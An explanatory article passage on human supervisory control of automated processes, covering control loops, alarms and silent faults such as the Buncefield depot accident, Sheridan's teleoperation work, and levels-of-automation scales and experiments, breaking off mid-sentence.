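# Supervisory control: people who watch the systems that watch an automated process

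## A process, its controller, its monitor and its supervisor

Supervisory control is a way of running a plant or a machine in which a computer makes the moment-to-moment adjustments, while a person sets its goals, watches the results and occasionally steps in to correct them. Engineers run pipelines, refineries, ships and satellites this way, and people who oversee AI agents and long training runs have recently begun to work in a similar way. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues developed the concept from the 1960s on.

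A supervisory control system has four parts. The *process* is the activity under control, whether physical, like water flowing through a tank, or computational. An *automated controller* acts on the process from moment to moment without a person. An *automated monitor* checks the process and its controller, and raises an alarm when a predefined condition occurs. The *supervisor* is the person who sets the automation's goals, watches both the controller and the monitor, and intervenes when needed. Since a monitor can check a reading every second of the day, it may be unclear what the supervisor adds. A single water tank can illustrate this question.

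### The control loop

Suppose a water tank is ten metres high, a factory draws water from it at an uneven rate, and the level should stay at six metres. A sensor called a level transmitter measures the depth and sends the reading to a computer. The computer compares the reading with the desired level, called the set point, calculates how far the supply valve should open, and sends a command to the motor that turns the valve. The valve and motor together form the actuator. As the inflow changes, the level shifts, the transmitter measures it again, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is the control loop, and the computer "closes" it by adjusting the valve without a person having to relay the reading.

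The example, though not its dimensions, comes from the US Department of Energy's *Instrumentation and Control, Module 7, Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities. The Department contrasts the tank with a pump that adds chemicals at a speed set by an operator. Nothing feeds the result back to the pump, so if the chemistry drifts, the pump keeps running at the same speed until the operator returns.

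Two lines of arithmetic describe the tank:

floor area × rate of rise = inflow − outflow

inflow = usual inflow + K × (set point − measured level)

The first line expresses conservation of water. The second is the simplest rule a controller can follow, where K sets how strongly the valve reacts to a given error. The first line uses the true water level, while the second uses only the measured level. The two levels agree as long as the transmitter works.

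Neither line includes a person, though an operator chose six metres and typed it in. The Department of Energy places that operator outside the control system but says that automatic control does not relieve the operator of responsibility for the facility. Someone has to check periodically that the controls work properly and be able to run the process by hand when they fail.

### From resetting controllers to watching them

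Automatic control loops are older than computers. Pneumatic controllers became standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries during the 1940s, according to Pitt's history of the field, *Taking a Look Back at Control*. Pitt describes a refinery that a US company designed for an Asian country in 1951. Government officials asked the company to remove most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have jobs reading gauges and turning valves. After careful study, the designers replied that the plant could not run without the controls.

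Operators still had to choose the set points and adjust them as conditions changed. In *Future of Supervisory Systems in Process Industries*, Nimmo and Cochran describe operators who adjusted controllers by hand while starting up a polymer plant. They often overcompensated, which introduced new disturbances into the process.

Computers took over this job in steps. Early in 1956, engineers from DuPont and the computer maker Burroughs linked a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. The computer turned about ten measurements into running figures for yield and losses. Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control Concepts*, used the trial to illustrate a halfway stage, in which the computer calculates and the operator reads the results and resets the controllers. At the next stage, the computer changes the set points itself. Freilich wrote that the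 operator then handles unusual situations outside the computer's program.

In March 1959 a computer called the RW-300 began to work in this second way at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* credits it with higher efficiency and lower catalyst costs. Pitt adds that it adjusted 19 parameters every hour and raised the conversion of propylene to gasoline from 80% to 91%. By his count the United States had 400 process computers by 1965 and Britain 54. (Nimmo and Cochran put the start of the computer era in the early 1970s, more than ten years after Port Arthur.)

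"Supervisory" first described the computer, which supervised the older pneumatic and electric controllers by changing their set points. If the computer stopped, the controllers kept the plant running. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer's memoir of work in paper mills, describes feeling "a bit spooked" on first entering a control room where an IBM 1800 was in charge and the knobs on the controllers turned with nobody touching them. Sheridan uses the word for the person who watches the computer.

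### Alarms, false alarms and silent faults

A person with nothing to adjust for hours needs a way to know when to act, so a second program, the automated monitor, runs alongside the tank's controller. It also receives the level reading and compares it with thresholds, such as eight metres at the top and four at the bottom. It checks that the controlling computer has power and is still sending signals. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), guidance from the US pipeline regulator, lists communication links and low batteries as safety-related points alongside pressures and tank levels.

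When a reading crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. US pipeline law, which FindLaw reproduces, defines an alarm as any audible or visible sign to the person on duty that equipment or processes are outside the safety limits their company set. The process industries' standard, ISA-18.2, is stricter because the condition must be one "requiring a response", in the wording quoted by Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*. Under that definition, a beep to mark that the supply pump has started as planned would not be an alarm.

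If interference on the cable pushes the reading to 8.3 metres for a few seconds while the water stands at six, the resulting alarm is a false alarm, meaning one with no fault behind it. PHMSA's definition is slightly wider and includes any alarm that can mislead the person on duty into believing in a condition that does not exist. An alarm set off by technicians testing the transmitter can be false in this sense if they forgot to warn the control room, but not if they warned it.

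An alarm can also be correct and still be a nuisance. When the water level fluctuates around eight metres, it repeatedly sets off and clears the alarm, which engineers call chattering. The usual fix, according to *Alarm Management* (2022), an NIH bulletin on running plants and buildings, is a deadband. For example, the alarm starts at 8.0 metres and clears only when the level has fallen to 7.8.

The opposite failure is a silent fault, one for which the automated monitor raises no alarm. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, water enters and leaves at 20 litres a second, and the transmitter sticks at 6.0 metres. The factory then cuts its draw to 12 litres a second. The controller computes an error of zero and leaves the valve where it is. The tank gains 8 litres a second, so the level rises by 1.44 metres an hour and the tank overflows after about two and three-quarter hours.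 The monitor compares 6.0 with 8.0 the whole time and raises no alarm.

Something similar happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The Competent Authority, made up of the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, investigated the accident and set out its causes in *Buncefield*. Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, and the reading on the control room display stopped changing. Three separate high-level alarms relied on this gauge, so none of them could sound.

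A fourth safeguard, an independent switch near the top of the tank, should have closed the incoming valves and sounded a final alarm. It did neither because nobody had fitted the padlock that holds its test lever in the working position; the manufacturer had not explained what the padlock was for. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37. The vapour exploded shortly after six o'clock, injuring more than 40 people but killing no one.

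*Control room management*, a rule in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, requires US pipeline companies to search for gaps of this kind. At least once a calendar month, they must identify every safety point that has given false alarms, been taken off scan, had its alarm inhibited, or had its reading replaced with a typed-in value for longer than the maintenance work required. All but the false alarms are silent faults that people created, usually for a good reason at the time.

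### Watching the monitor and watching the process

Two supervisors in the same post can do quite different jobs. One waits for alarms, and so learns only of faults that the alarm program's designers foresaw, provided the sensors work. The other also checks the overnight trend of the tank's level, the flow through the supply pipe or yesterday's log, or sends a technician to inspect the tank.

The supervisors on duty at Buncefield that night relied on the alarms. Their screen could show the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Anyone who brought that window forward would have known that a flat line during a delivery meant trouble. The tank's gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August.

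But the supervisors also had little other information to consult. They had no reading of the flow in the pipeline that fed the tank, and nobody told them when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Some had started using a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, which was crude but did not depend on the gauge.

Software could also have made the comparison. The Competent Authority writes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level failed to match the filling data. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes a function already installed in 2005 that let the operator enter the movement expected in a tank and could raise an alarm if there was a discrepancy. Apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912. On either account, someone would have had to think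 of the check and switch it on beforehand.

The water tank is a harder case than Buncefield, because a steady reading of six metres is also what good control would produce. The supervisor can't detect the fault from the level display any more than the monitor can, since both depend on the stuck transmitter. But if the flow meters show 20 litres a second going in and 12 coming out, the level must be rising, so a supervisor who compares the flows with the level display can find the fault without an alarm. People on long shifts may not make this comparison, and once someone has thought of it, a programmer can add it to the monitor.

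PHMSA makes a related distinction when it decides who falls under its rules. American pipeline law calls the person at the screen a "controller", the word that engineers otherwise use for the machine. The term covers someone who watches the screens and telephones a technician to turn a valve, as well as the person on duty at a pipeline that puts itself into a safe state automatically. It does not cover business staff who follow the same screens but have no duty to put things right. It also excludes someone who watches a few alarm lights from a distance and acts when one comes on, because that person has no computer screen and keyboard to work with.

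### Three ways to staff the tank

An on-site supervisor sits at the control station for as long as the tank runs and can look things up whether or not an alarm has sounded. "On site" means at the control station, which may be far from the process. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines a pipeline control room by its staff's responsibility for "remotely monitoring and controlling" the line, and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009) notes that a single pipeline may run for thousands of miles. The control room can be in another state or in Canada.

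A person on call has to answer when the monitor sends a notification but does not watch the tank, so a silent fault does not prompt a call. When a notification does arrive, the person may be at home or asleep and needs time to wake up, log in or drive over. Some pipeline companies work this way outside office hours. PHMSA discusses operators who staff the console from eight to five on weekdays and rely on callout the rest of the time, and it counts on-call duty as working time when it assesses fatigue.

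In lights-out operation, nobody is at the control station for a planned period, and the tank runs through the night on its controller and any automatic shut-off its designers included. PHMSA's guidance allows for control rooms that are "planned to be unattended" for part of the day, but still requires a formal hand-over at the end of the shift. "Lights-out" means only that the control room is unattended, so a plant can run this way with an engineer on call by telephone or with nobody to call until the morning shift arrives.

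## Sheridan's concept of supervisory control

Sheridan's early research concerned machines that nobody could easily reach, such as a mechanical arm on the Moon with an operator on Earth. Supervisory control began as a way to operate such an arm despite the delay between moving a control and seeing the result.

### Working an arm through a delay

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces remote arms to Argonne National Laboratory, a nuclear research laboratory, around 1945. An operator outside a sealed cell moved a control arm, and mechanical linkages made a second arm inside the cell copy the movement. Over a few metres the copy was practically immediate. But a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth would see the effect of a movement there at least 2.6 seconds after making it.

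Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple handling task took under a delay. In some circumstances, they found, they could predict the time from measurements that did not depend on the delay at all. Operators tend to fall into a steady habit known as "move and wait": they move the arm a little, stop until the picture catches up, and move again. Later experiments at MIT confirmed that the time taken rises in step with the number of waits. In simplified form:

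time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay

Suppose a job takes one minute without a delay but requires 40 waits when there is a delay. If each wait lasts 2.6 seconds, the waits add 104 seconds, and the job takes nearly three times as long.

*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) reports Ferrell's finding that a delay made remote handling slow, perhaps intolerably so for a complex task, but still possible. Some engineers had supposed that a delay would make it impossible. The distance to the Moon is fixed, so any large time saving has to come from reducing the number of times the operator waits.

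In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) therefore proposed putting a computer at the far end, where it could make limited decisions under supervision from home base. The operator might send a single command to grasp a block. The computer would then close the fingers, read the touch sensors and correct the grip, with no delay between sensor and motor. In the terms used for the water tank, the control loop closes on the Moon, and only the set points travel from Earth.

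McCandlish tested supervisory control on a simulated arm at MIT. His subjects steered a pair of fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and place it in a hole, and could call on automatic routines for the three parts that needed precision, which were gripping the block, finding the hole, and setting the block down. The routines helped when the task was hard to do directly, but they took more training and did more to ease the strain of watching than to save time. McCandlish also reports, on evidence he calls anecdotal, that operators tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, got a clearer result with their own system, which showed an advantage for supervisory control both with a three-second delay and with none.

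### Under the sea

Undersea work involved danger as well as delay. In 1966 a lost American hydrogen bomb lay on an underwater slope off Palomares in Spain, with its parachute drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while attaching a marker and stayed farther away afterwards, so an unmanned vehicle called CURV made the attachments and raised the bomb. In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan recall the episode and cite an account of 39 emergencies, involving 22 submersibles, that all endangered or killed people.

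An unmanned vehicle needs no life support, so it can be cheaper. In Brooks and Sheridan's figures for underwater welding, it has the lowest cost per hour on the bottom at any depth beyond about 40 metres. But divers worked about four times as fast as remote arms, so the hourly cost overstates the vehicle's advantage.

Moving the operator to a ship on the surface brought the delay back. A cable carries signals quickly, but a long one is heavy and drags in the water. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at only about 1,600 metres a second. At 6,100 metres, deep enough to reach 98% of the ocean floor, sending a command and receiving its result takes about 7.6 seconds, almost three times as long as a radio signal's round trip to the Moon. Experiments on space manipulation had already shown that delay could make tasks take four or more times as long.

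Danger was a reason to keep the person away from the arm, and delay was a reason not to steer each movement remotely. Brooks and Sheridan explain why a person should still supervise it by quoting Sheridan: "We automate what we understand and can predict", and one hopes a human supervisor takes care of the rest. Undersea jobs often differ each time, and engineers did not yet know how to build a robot that could handle them alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the whole field, from sensors and propulsion to programming languages, and contains a well-known ten-level scale of automation.

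### What counts as supervisory control

Sheridan's group defined supervisory control in 1978 as a hierarchical arrangement between a person and a machine. The machine has its own sensors, actuators and computer, and can decide and act alone for short periods under restricted conditions. The person monitors it from a distance and intermittently operates it directly or reprograms it.

By then the idea was spreading to power stations and aircraft, where the operator might sit close to the machinery. In February 1983, nine specialists met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, at a US National Research Council workshop. Their report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), gives a strict definition of supervisory control and a broader one.

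Under the strict definition of supervisory control, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world) and the environment. The broader definition also covers cases where a computer combines complex data into a simplified display, or turns a person's command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. A machine that carries out a stored sequence of movements without checking the results would fit only the broader definition.

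Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the person at the screen may be unable to tell which kind of system is running, because everything passes through the computer. If the display shows a valve 40% open, the figure could be a measurement or just the last command.

A household thermostat almost fits the strict definition. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, occasionally changes the setting and can read the temperature, while the thermostat closes the loop through its sensor and the boiler. Whether it contains a "computer" is doubtful, but the computer is just a few relays in Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example, a lift attendant who presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. However, they also say that the key characteristic of supervisory control is an intelligent computer, akin to a knowledgeable member of staff, between the person and the process. Later usage in robotics is also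 demanding. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places supervisory control at the opposite extreme from direct control and expects the robot to have substantial intelligence.

The thermostat is a poor example of supervisory control mainly because the householder sets it and forgets about it. If the same device cooled a vaccine store, and a pharmacist monitored the temperature record and took over when the cooling faltered, that would be supervisory control, even though the machine has hardly any intelligence.

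A pilot using an autopilot chooses a heading and an altitude, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold them, and the pilot watches and can disconnect it. This arrangement meets the 1978 definition except for the distance, and Sheridan later wrote that the subordinate machine need not be remote. If the pilot instead flies by hand, following a steering cue that a computer computes from several instruments, the arrangement meets only the broader definition.

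An alarm desk whose staff can see the alarms from a hundred buildings but can only telephone someone else fails the strict definition, because the staff receive information from the computer but cannot set or adjust anything. The desk may pass the broader definition if the computer condenses the readings into a useful summary, but hardly if it just lists alarms. Sheridan's glossary of March 1984, in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes a person who both interprets what is happening and gives the computer subgoals, and the desk's staff only interpret. The desk and the engineer who answers the telephone could together count as a supervisor if the engineer can reach the controls.

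### The supervisor's functions

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps, which the water tank can illustrate.

*Plan.* The supervisor decides what the automation should do and when it should stop. If the factory will draw heavily from noon, the supervisor may plan to raise the level to seven metres by eleven o'clock.

*Teach.* The supervisor puts the plan into a form that the computer can carry out. For the tank this means typing in a set point and a time. For a mechanical arm it may mean writing a program or guiding the arm through the movements. (Sheridan and Hennessy call this step "instructing".)

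When monitoring, the supervisor watches the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory and makes small adjustments, for example from 7.0 to 6.9 metres. The controller keeps working throughout.

The supervisor *intervenes* by breaking into the control loop to stop a task, start another, deal with an emergency or work the process by hand. People and machines may share this step. In a nuclear power station, automatic safeguards respond to extreme conditions, while the supervisor takes the follow-up actions and handles the whole response to less threatening failures.

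The supervisor *learns* from the experience to plan better next time, for instance by starting to fill the tank at ten instead of half past ten.

The steps also feed back into one another at different speeds. Within the monitoring step, watching and adjusting alternate quickly. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, since the computer needs new instructions before it can resume. What the supervisor learns from experience affects planning only after a long interval.

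Sheridan sometimes lists five functions and sometimes six. In *Automation*, the additional function is diagnosing problems, which he places between monitoring and intervening. In his March 1984 paper, it is discovering when the machine has failed or finished its task. Noticing a problem is different work from finding its cause. A low reading on the tank could come from a leak, a blocked supply pipe or a faulty transmitter, and opening the supply valve further would be a mistake in at least one of these cases. Sheridan says diagnosis is hard partly because a component that is not in use may fail without producing any abnormal reading, and because an abnormal reading may come from a fault well upstream.

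### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a computer *share* control when both work on the same task at the same time. Brooks and Sheridan imagine a mechanical arm that carries an open container of liquid. The operator steers the arm while the computer keeps the hand level so that nothing spills. Here the computer relieves the operator of part of the work. It can also extend what the operator can do, as a power tool does.

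The operator and the computer *trade* control when one hands the whole task to the other and later takes it back. McCandlish's routines worked this way. While a routine was running, the computer ignored the operator's steering, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time. Control returned to the operator when the routine finished.

Trading gives the supervisor more freedom, but a supervisor who handed over the arm ten minutes ago may have been looking at something else and has to find out where the arm is before taking over. Sharing largely avoids this difficulty because the supervisor is already steering the arm and knows where it is.

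### Unscrewing a nut

Thurston Brooks built SUPERMAN, a "system for supervisory manipulation", at MIT in the late 1970s for his master's thesis, with Sheridan as his adviser. It connected a computer to a pair of Argonne-type arms, in which a working arm copies the movements of a control arm. The operator could control the working arm directly, or press a series of buttons to write a short program for the computer to run.

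One such program removes a nut from a bolt. The operator places the hand on the nut, records the position and sets the force of the grip. Then the operator turns the hand through half a circle and records that position. The next commands make the arm pull gently away from the bolt and measure the resistance. If the resistance is above 100 on the system's scale, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, opens its fingers and returns to the first position for another half turn. If the resistance is lower, the nut has come free and the program ends with the nut in the hand.

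The program stores the positions relative to one another, not to the room, so the operator can remove a different nut by bringing the hand to it and pressing a button. A second program, which drops the nut into a box, uses fixed positions because the box is always in the same place. The operator can join the two programs and start both with a single button.

| What happens | Function |
|---|---|
| The operator decides to remove the nuts with one reusable program and collect them in the box | Plan |
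| The operator records the positions, grip and force test, saves the program, and starts it at a new nut | Teach |
| The computer turns the nut, pulls, tests the force, and repeats or stops | None: this is the automated controller's work |
| The operator watches the arm and the nut | Monitor |
| The operator pulls on the control arm or presses "stop" | Intervene |
| The operator finds that the force limit is too low and chooses a better one for next time | Learn, then plan and teach again |

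While a program ran, only the working arm moved, so the control arm no longer matched it when the operator took over. SUPERMAN had a "takeover" state to remove this mismatch, after which the operator could either keep control or let the program continue.

The force test replaces a decision that the operator would otherwise make after every half turn, but it fails easily. If the fingers slip off the nut, the arm meets no resistance, and the program ends as if the nut were free. The computer then moves the empty hand to the box and opens it. If the thread has seized and the whole bolt turns with the nut, the resistance never falls, and the program repeats forever because it has no limit on the number of turns. The computer detects neither fault unless somebody has added a separate check, but an operator with a clear view could spot either within a few turns.

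Brooks compared the system with several forms of manual control on six tasks, including removing nuts, fetching tools, operating a valve and digging. The tests had no delay and a good view, which favour a human operator. Supervisory control could still improve on every form of manual control except the best, in which the control arm pushed back on the operator's hand with the force the working arm met.

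That exception matters less at a distance. When force signals return late to the hand moving the control, they push it in response to something that happened seconds ago, and the arm can become unstable. Sheridan writes that both theory and experiment have shown that this kind of continuous force feedback does not work under a time delay. The manual method that did about as well as SUPERMAN in the laboratory would therefore be unusable in its ordinary form on the Moon, or on an undersea vehicle that communicates by sound.

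### The manager and the staff

The word "supervisor" comes from offices and factories. Sheridan and Hennessy credit Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 article with comparing a person who directs automated machines to a manager who directs staff. The comparison contains several claims, and some are more accurate than others.

A manager gives general directions and leaves the details to the staff. SUPERMAN's operator can also give a general direction, by pressing one button, but must first specify every movement involved. A new employee told to "take the nuts off and put them in the box" needs less explanation because they already know what a nut is. Richer command languages do not entirely remove this work. McCandlish quotes a warning that the closer a formal language comes to ordinary speech, the harder a person has to work to fit a request to what the system can accept.

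Staff also condense what they know into a report for the manager. Computers summarize well in normal operation, and a supervisor could not follow a complicated process without such summaries. But when something goes wrong, a summary that leaves out the lower levels can make it very difficult to see what state the system is in. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest a choice of displays, some with more direct access to the details, just as a manager could go down to the workshop and look.

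The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved. With machines, the supervisor's involvement depends on how capable the supervisor *believes* them to be. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators who distrust a reliable system may spend a lot of time checking it, or do the job themselves. Operators can also trust a system too much. In a 1982 study that Sheridan and Hennessy cite, relative novices sometimes handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. Managers also misjudge their staff, but they can ask them how sure they are.

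The analogy is weakest when an order is bad. A competent subordinate can say that the order makes no sense or will defeat its purpose. SUPERMAN would keep twisting a seized bolt until someone stopped it. McCandlish hoped for a machine that would ask for further instructions when it could not do as it was told, but that covers only impossible orders. An order to fill the water tank to nine metres the day before the roof is repaired is possible, so the controller would carry it out. A programmer can make the computer reject certain orders, such as one for a level above the rim, but has to think of them in advance.

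A supervisor cannot pass responsibility to a machine as a manager can pass some of it to a deputy. Yet Sheridan includes "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways in which automation can alienate people from their work, along with separation from the task, loss of skill, an erratic mental workload and the sense of not being productive. The supervisor of a smoothly running tank also has to stay with it, whereas a manager whose staff need no help can usually find something else to do.

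## Levels of automation and the place of supervisory control on them

How much a supervisor has to do depends on how much of the deciding and acting the designer has given to the machine. Engineers describe that division as a *level of automation*, on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles, has ten levels.

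The original table was three pages long, according to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). Most people who cite it use a shortened version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Both versions appear below in plain words.

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
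| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
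| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always reports |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | The computer acts and reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | The computer acts and decides whether to report |
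| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

Suppose the factory will draw heavily from noon, so the water tank should be fuller by then. At level 4 of the 2000 version, the computer suggests a set point of seven metres. At level 5, it waits for someone to press "accept". At level 6, it shows a countdown and changes the set point unless someone cancels. At level 7, it makes the change and displays a message, and at level 8, it records the change only in a log that someone has to open.

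The change in wording at level 6 matters most to a supervisor. In the 1978 version, the person had "plenty of time" to stop the action, but in the 2000 version the computer allows only "a restricted time to veto". Neither version specifies how long. The 2000 version also widened the scale at both ends. In 1978, the computer at level 1 carried out the undersea operator's decision, and the computer at level 10 might report what it had done.

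The shortened 2000 list also leaves out the person's part. Sheridan and Verplank's table had one column for the person and another for the computer, with arrows between them. One arrow ran from the person's request for options to the computer's list, and another from the person's approval to the start of the action.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly concern choosing and carrying out an action, but a computer can also collect and interpret information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a hospital computer might diagnose a patient automatically and leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor.

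The water tank's controller and its alarm program look quite different when rated in this way.

| Stage | Automated controller | Automated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: it reads the level continuously | High: it reads the level and checks power and signals |
| Analysing | High: it subtracts the reading from the set point | High: it compares the reading with its thresholds |
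| Deciding | High: it works out the valve opening and asks nobody | Low: it leaves the response to the supervisor |
| Acting | High: the motor turns the valve | Low: it sounds an alarm and moves nothing |

A "high" rating doesn't require any cleverness. The controller's analysis is a single subtraction, but no person takes part in it.

A designer could raise the monitor's ratings one stage at a time. An alarm message that listed the likely causes would raise its rating for analysis, and one that recommended closing the supply valve would raise its rating for deciding to about level 4. The independent switch at Buncefield was supposed to close the incoming valves itself as well as sound an alarm, which would have given it a high rating at all four stages.

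The ratings also stay the same when the transmitter sticks. Both programs go on gathering information automatically, and the information is wrong.

### Is supervisory control a level?

Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation and supervisory control as two separate ideas. The levels were a way to gain some of the benefits of an autonomous machine without building one. More than thirty years later, in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (2011), Sheridan was still trying to sharpen the distinctions between these terms.

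Supervisory control in Sheridan's sense can span several levels. The tank's supervisor may approve each new set point (level 5), have a chance to cancel it (level 6) or read about it afterwards (levels 7 and 8). Level 10 is excluded, at least in the 2000 version, because a supervisor cannot correct a computer that ignores human input. These levels apply only to the choice of set point. The controller moves the valve from moment to moment without waiting for human input, so that decision is always at level 7 or above.

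Mica Endsley and David Kaber, two engineers who study how people work with automation, named one level of their automation scale "Supervisory Control". They designed the scale to suit piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remote manipulation. They divided the work in these fields into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley allocate the functions as follows.

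| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
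| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At level 9, the computer makes the plans, chooses among them and carries them out. The person and the computer share the monitoring, and the person can intervene. If the computer alone does the monitoring, the system is at level 10.

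Supervisory control leaves the human less to do in Endsley and Kaber's table of automation levels than in Sheridan's use of the term. For example, the operator of SUPERMAN, an MIT system that could unscrew a nut, worked out the movements, chose the force limit and started the program, which the computer then carried out. Endsley and Kaber's table would class this as Batch Processing, six levels below Supervisory Control. A water tank whose supervisor types in the set point would also be classed as Batch Processing.

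Airliners show the same mismatch. In a 1999 project for NASA, described in Mississippi State University and SA Technologies' *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, Kaber's team placed the MD-11's automatic flight modes on this scale. The modes generally ranked low and often only helped pilots carry out actions they had already decided on. The aircraft had no expert system that could generate flight plans, judge their safety and efficiency, and pick the best, so the team had to assume one to model Supervisory Control. Yet a pilot who sets a heading and watches the autopilot hold it is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense.

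An experimental result for "Supervisory Control" on Endsley and Kaber's scale is about someone who watches a computer that both plans and acts. It may not apply to an operator who does the planning.

### Thirty students and a screen of moving boxes

Endsley and Kaber devised their scale because of a problem they call being *out of the loop*. A person who no longer controls a process directly may lose track of its state, or lose the skill to run it. In their example, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Kaber and Endsley hoped that levels in the middle of the scale would keep people involved enough to avoid this problem.

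They tested all ten levels with what was effectively a computer game. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. Participants earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the deadline. Partly eliminating a box earned nothing, and there were always more boxes than participants could eliminate, so they needed a strategy.

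Thirty university students took part in four ten-minute trials. During two of the trials, the automation failed three times, at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. During the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next, knowledge that researchers call *situation awareness*.

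While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at Action Support and Batch Processing. At both levels the student alone decided what to do; the computer helped carry out the decision at Action Support and carried it out entirely at Batch Processing. Students who generated options jointly with the computer dealt with fewer boxes than those who generated them alone. Endsley and Kaber's fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that joint generation was also worse than generation by the computer alone. It made little difference whether the student or the computer selected the final option.

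The levels rank differently by how many boxes students missed. Students let the most boxes reach the deadline under Manual Control, and the fewest under Rigid System and Automated Decision Making. A designer who wanted high output would therefore choose a different level from one who wanted few misses.

After a failure, Batch Processing went from one of the best levels to one of the worst. Students who had worked at that level, or at Automated Decision Making, took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. At both levels they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and paid too little attention to the system's current state. Students who had selected boxes one at a time recovered better. The general conclusion in the 1999 account is that taking a person out of implementation harms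 recovery.

But situation awareness followed a different pattern. Students under Supervisory Control and Full Automation understood the priorities and progress of the tasks better than students who worked by hand. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students had more time to look at the boxes because they had fewer other things to do. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people lose track of a process because a machine runs it.

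The trials can't establish how well a supervisor would do on a night shift. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to get very bored, and three failures in that time would keep most people alert. In each failure, the computer also handed over the work, whereas a silent fault can leave a controller running normally on a false reading.

Kaber's thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, used a similar task with thirty people, five of the levels and a second task of watching a gauge. He also varied the share of time the automation was on, from none to all. Batch Processing again gave the best overall performance. That share of time had little effect on performance in the main task, but it largely determined the workload people reported and how well they watched the gauge.

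### Combining eighteen experiments

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kaber's, in a meta-analysis that became central to the argument about levels. The experiments measured such different things that the analysis used only rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated, counting both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. It also ranked the results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

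A number called Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed. If there are no ties,

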